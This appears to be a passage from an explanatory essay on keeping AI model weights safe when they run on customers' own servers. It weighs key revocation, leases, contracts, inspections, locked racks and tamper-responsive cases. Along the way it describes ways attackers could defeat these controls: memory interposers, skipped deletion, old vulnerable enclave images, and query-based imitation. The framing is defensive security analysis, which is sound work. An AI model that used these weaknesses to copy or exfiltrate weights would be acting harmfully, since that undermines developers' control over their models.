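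A developer can try to withdraw a model from a customer's server by disabling the model's key. In Nvidia's test of this, the model is expected to fail to decrypt the next time the server starts. A server that is already running has the weights in memory, so it could keep answering questions for months. A 24-hour lease would reduce that to a day if the software in the enclave deletes the weights when the lease ends, but an attacker who controls that software can skip the deletion.

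Neither method affects a copy of the weights that has left the enclave. If the developer discovers a theft and disables the key, the hospital's model stops working but the stolen copy keeps running.

**Ruling out old software.** The customer chooses which version of the image to start, so if the policy still accepts an old version, the customer could use a known flaw in it to copy the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". The developer has to remove old versions from the policy promptly, which may require visiting the site if it is air-gapped.

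The customer can also keep the encrypted weights and wait for the key to leak or for someone to break the cipher. Changing the key later doesn't protect a copy encrypted with the old one.

### Contracts, inspections and locked racks

A contract protects best against theft by the customer as an organisation. A hospital, for example, has a reputation to lose and probably little use for a stolen model. But a contract won't deter a burglar, and a dishonest technician may expect not to get caught. A government could also order the customer to hand over the server. This is a particular concern because, as Pogorelec notes, some of the demand comes from sovereign clouds, which keep a model within one country's borders.

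Compensation may also fall far short of the loss. If the weights are worth $1 billion and the customer can pay at most $50 million, the developer can recover at most 5% of their value. The developer first has to prove which customer leaked the model, which is easier if each customer's copy has a different watermark.

A developer that can't see the questions and answers can't tell when a customer is using millions of them to train an imitation of the model. The developer can forbid this in the contract and build a usage limit into the enclave software, which the customer can't change without failing attestation.

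Inspections are unlikely to catch an attack in progress. If inspectors make four unannounced visits a year and an interposer is in the server for one day, they have about a 1% chance of finding it. They are more likely to notice a broken seal or a replaced part, especially if they have photographs and serial numbers from the installation. An interposer in a memory slot may leave no trace once removed, so the seal on the case is important.

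A locked rack mainly delays an intruder, and it doesn't delay a customer who has the key. If the developer kept the key instead, a hospital would have to wait for the developer's technician whenever a fan failed. A camera and a door sensor that report to the developer would show when someone opened the rack. The customer could disconnect them, so the developer would have to treat a loss of signal as a possible break-in and withhold the next decryption key until someone had checked the server. Customers would sometimes have a key withheld because of an ordinary network failure.

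### Cases that respond to tampering

A tamper-responsive enclosure can act much faster than a guard. Some hardware security modules surround their circuits with a mesh of fine wires. If someone drills through the mesh, a battery-powered circuit erases the keys almost immediately.

Heat makes a sealed case much harder to build for a large server. The server that Google Cloud's *Installation requirements* specifies for Gemini draws up to 11 kW. If the air warms by 15 °C as it passes through, removing that much heat takes about 0.6 cubic metres of air a second, which requires large openings that an attacker could use. Water that warms by 10 °C could carry the same heat at about 16 litres a minute, through two pipes. A liquid-cooled server could therefore have a mostly closed case, but every repair inside it would still set off the alarm.

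A simpler option is a switch that cuts the power when someone opens the case. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the keys that protect the memory of the virtual machine and the GPU are temporary, and the system destroys them when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets. After a power cut, the server would have to request the model's key again.

The intruder could get around the switch by fitting an interposer while the power is off, closing the case and restarting the server. The usual attestation evidence covers the chips, firmware and software, so it wouldn't show that anyone had opened the case. The server would also need a battery-powered sensor that records each opening and signs its own report. The key-release policy could then require a clean report from the sensor as well as from the processor and GPU. An erased or withheld key is less dangerous on this server than on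 a heart monitor, as long as the hospital doesn't use the model for urgent care.

All these measures have to work at every site, because each customer has the same weights. If a developer ships a model to 200 customers and each site has a 0.1% chance of theft in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year is about 18%, compared with 2% for 20 customers. A developer can limit the damage by keeping its newest model in its own data centres and sending customers an older or smaller one.
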